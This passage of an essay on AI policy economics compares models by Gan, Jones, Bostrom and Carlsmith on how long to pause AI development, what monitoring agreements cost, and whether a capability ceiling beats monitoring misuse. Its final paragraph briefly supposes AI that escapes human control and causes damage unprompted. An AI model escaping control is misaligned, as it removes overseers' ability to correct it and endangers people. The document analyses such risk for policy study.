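| Both countries have equal computing power | The agreement never works |

Matching safety research helps because it makes complying with the agreement safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends.

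The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the values for illustration and has no evidence for some of them. When he uses a much higher risk of catastrophe from a race, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also assumes that temporarily overtaking the other country is a decisive advantage. In the main example, the stronger country would still be first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

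The underlying problem seems real, though, and it also applies to Dean and Larsen's cap. Their scheme would keep a growing number of chips serving customers, and a company could later switch those chips back to research. Their logs might make cheating easier to detect, and easier detection helped a great deal in Gan's model.

But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it reveals. A log that names a company's researchers, code, datasets and customers would be very useful to a rival government. Countries would probably accept foreign audits more readily if inspectors could check how a company used its chips without seeing those details.

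## Estimates of what a delay in AI would cost

Any limit on AI research or training postpones the benefits of better models, which could include medicines that save lives. Several researchers have tried to calculate how much risk would justify the wait. Depending on the assumptions, their answers range from never using advanced AI to using it despite a 97% chance that it kills everyone.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

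In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also carries a small chance that the AI kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached.

Jones compares the growth from one more year, *g*, with the risk from that year, *δ*. People value being alive at more than what they spend, so he multiplies the risk by *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, this is about $250,000 divided by $40,000, or roughly 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as *δv* is less than *g*, so society should stop when consumption reaches the level *c\** at which

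$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. If the risk is 1% a year, *g/δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, *g/δ* is 5, and society should not use the AI at all because *v* is already higher than that.

How long *v* takes to reach 10 depends on *γ* (gamma), the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if *γ* is 3, a quarter as much. The table shows Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year.

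| *γ* | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so Jones expects them to be more willing to take the gamble than rich people.

### The value of longer lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI and takes a single risk immediately, or never adopts it. Adoption raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would lengthen the average life from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable risk is

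$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}}$$

where *U* is the total welfare of everyone over time. If *γ* is 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. With a death rate of *m*, the total per person alive today is then

$$U = \frac{7}{0.01 + m} - \frac{1}{0.01 + m + g}$$

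This gives a total of 325 without AI and 342 with AI if death rates don't change, so society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the total rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

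When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while a longer life justifies a large one. The case for taking big risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medical advances that extend life, and on whether people could get the same advances some other way.

In the second model, a society that turns AI down never gets the longer lives AI would bring. The model therefore measures the loss from a permanent ban, which is much larger than the loss from a delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model, and in August 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden cases in which pausing was the best choice.

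### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

The 97% figure comes from Nick Bostrom, who considered only people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If it succeeds, its medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

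$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33.3%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Another year of waiting is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk of a fatal launch by more than the share of people who die that year. The best delay in years is

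$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the risk today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A negative answer means launching immediately is best.

| Remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
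|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes fairly slow progress. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little. According to the formula, if safety research makes 10% progress a year, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, which is still high.

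A longer delay is better for people who care less about the distant future, because they place less value on centuries of extra life. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% progress a year, discounting future years by 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system directly. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years, and it is often best to reach that stage sooner. His argument therefore supports a temporary cap on release much more than an early cap on training.

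He also thinks a pause could do harm. Development might move into secret or military projects, a temporary ban might become permanent, and enforcement might require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading company gives up some of its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

The best date also varies between people. Someone who is very old or seriously ill may not survive even a short delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch.

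### Future generations

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected that the omission largely determines the answer, and that people now alive care about their children and humanity's future as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he does not endorse as the whole truth. In a 2003 paper that counted future people, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

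His formula also treats an X% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing X% of people. If a launch killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, which is better than 40. Very few people would agree to that. Jones's model has the same feature, and he acknowledges that many people would want to be more careful about extinction.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström also worries that politicians might take Bostrom's paper literally as a guide to policy, although Bostrom writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

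Giving more weight to future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. When Jones does so, with *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this again assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. If waiting only delayed the longer lives by 20 years, future generations would lose very little, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever living.

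### Carlsmith on when restraint is worthwhile

Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, gives future generations much weight and favours a longer delay than Bostrom does. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith adds a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

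Carlsmith also considers Bostrom's annual death rate of 1 in 40 too high. It implies 200 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress a year, lowering the rate to 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The lower rate would be wrong for a very long delay, since it implies that people have 133 years left on average, but it is more accurate for the next decade.

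A delay may also be easier to agree on than people assume. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. If the rival goes slowly, racing raises your own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you would probably rather go slowly too. Each country then mainly needs to be confident that the other is going slowly. The argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

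These arguments assume that governments can start and stop a delay sensibly. Carlsmith worries that, in practice, enforcement would concentrate power and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries. Governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than tracking chips to be confident that nobody in the world was secretly improving AI methods. Carlsmith still wants governments to have the option of slowing down, but does not think they should demand proof of safety before resuming, because other dangers continue during a delay.

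### Guesses about risk and safety progress

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". In his first model, with *γ* at 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Estimates of what a pause would achieve are just as sensitive to their assumptions. When Gan doubled the assumed length of the final stage of AI development from 18 months to 36, the chance of catastrophe under an agreed two-year pause rose from 6.7% to 26.1%.

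Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk either, although this largely determines how long it is worth waiting. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) looks for a policy that would work even if the research turned out to be fairly unproductive. Under this policy, a company spends some months using all its computing power for safety research, then develops its models at the originally planned pace. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late therefore needs an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the original pace, and can use much of the rest for safety.

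At the lowest research productivity for which its promises hold, this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, customers lose as little as 4.1%, depending on the version of the policy. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not estimate how much lost service a given reduction in risk is worth.

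The case for spending more on safety depends less on exact numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value Americans implicitly place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

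### Narrow AI as a substitute for general AI

A ceiling on general AI would sacrifice far fewer benefits if narrow systems, built for one kind of task, could supply most of them. The best example so far is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Its predictions help researchers understand diseases and design drugs, but it cannot write software or plan a cyberattack.

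However, Anthropic's general model Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at a task related to gene therapy. Aguirre wants to build only "Tool AI", but Carlsmith expects that giving up general AI would sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes. Narrow systems probably work best where scientists already have plenty of data and a clear question. Bostrom hopes for treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, but someone would first have to work out which questions to ask.

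Narrow AI could change the calculation even if it fell short of superintelligence. Suppose it helped doctors halve the death rate Bostrom assumes, so that people had 80 years left instead of 40. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress a year, his formula then gives a best delay of 6.6 years instead of 8 months, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

A reader on LessWrong complained that Bostrom had not estimated how likely such medical advances were. Bostrom agreed that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, but in his paper he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies to superintelligence too. His main model lowers the death rate on the day of a successful launch, so it overstates the harm of each year of delay.

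### Comparing a ceiling with monitoring

Jones, Bostrom and Carlsmith compare slower AI with faster AI, but none of them compares a cap on capability with letting AI advance and monitoring how people use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) comes closer because it combines benefits, the losses from delay and harm from misuse in one calculation, but it compares withholding a model's weights with publishing them.

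A simple version of the missing comparison is that a ceiling is preferable when

$$F + H_c < B + H_m$$

*F* is the benefit people forgo under the ceiling, and *H*<sub>c</sub> is the expected harm that remains under it. *B* is the burden of monitoring, which includes staff, computing, lost privacy, false alarms and self-censorship. *H*<sub>m</sub> is the expected harm that monitoring misses.

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that more capable AI would bring benefits worth $300 billion a year. Without a ceiling or monitoring, each year would also carry a 2% chance that somebody misuses it to cause $50 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 trillion. A ceiling prevents 90% of that harm and monitoring prevents 70%. Monitoring costs each of a billion users the equivalent of $50 a year. In billions of dollars, the totals are

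$$\text{Ceiling: } 300 + 100 = 400 \qquad \text{Monitoring: } 50 + 300 = 350$$

Monitoring is better than the ceiling by $50 billion. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others unchanged, to make the ceiling better.

| Input | Value in the example | The ceiling is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefits | $300 billion | Below $250 billion |
| Burden of monitoring per user | $50 | Above $100 |
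| Harm that monitoring prevents | 70% | Below 65% |
| Harm that the ceiling prevents | 90% | Above 95% |
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 2% | Above 2.5% |

The choice between monitoring and a capability ceiling is most sensitive to the share of harm that monitoring prevents. The ceiling would be better if monitoring let through a sixth more harm. The burden on users would have to double to change the result. A capable open-weight model could easily cause a one-sixth increase in the harm let through, but the ceiling would then help only if it covered the model before its release.

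The forgone benefits depend on how strict the ceiling is and how long it lasts. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 seem to have set programmers back by only about four weeks, while a ban on large training runs could set them back by years. If narrow AI replaced a fifth of the $300 billion, the ceiling's benefits would also exceed its costs. The example leaves out the cost of inspecting chips and laboratories, which would reduce the ceiling's net benefit.

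It also covers only misuse, while Bostrom and Carlsmith are mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control, which monitoring customers does little to prevent. Suppose AI could also cause $50 trillion of damage without anyone asking it to, and that the ceiling would prevent 90% of this harm and monitoring none. A yearly chance of such damage of just over 0.1% would then be enough to make the ceiling the better option.
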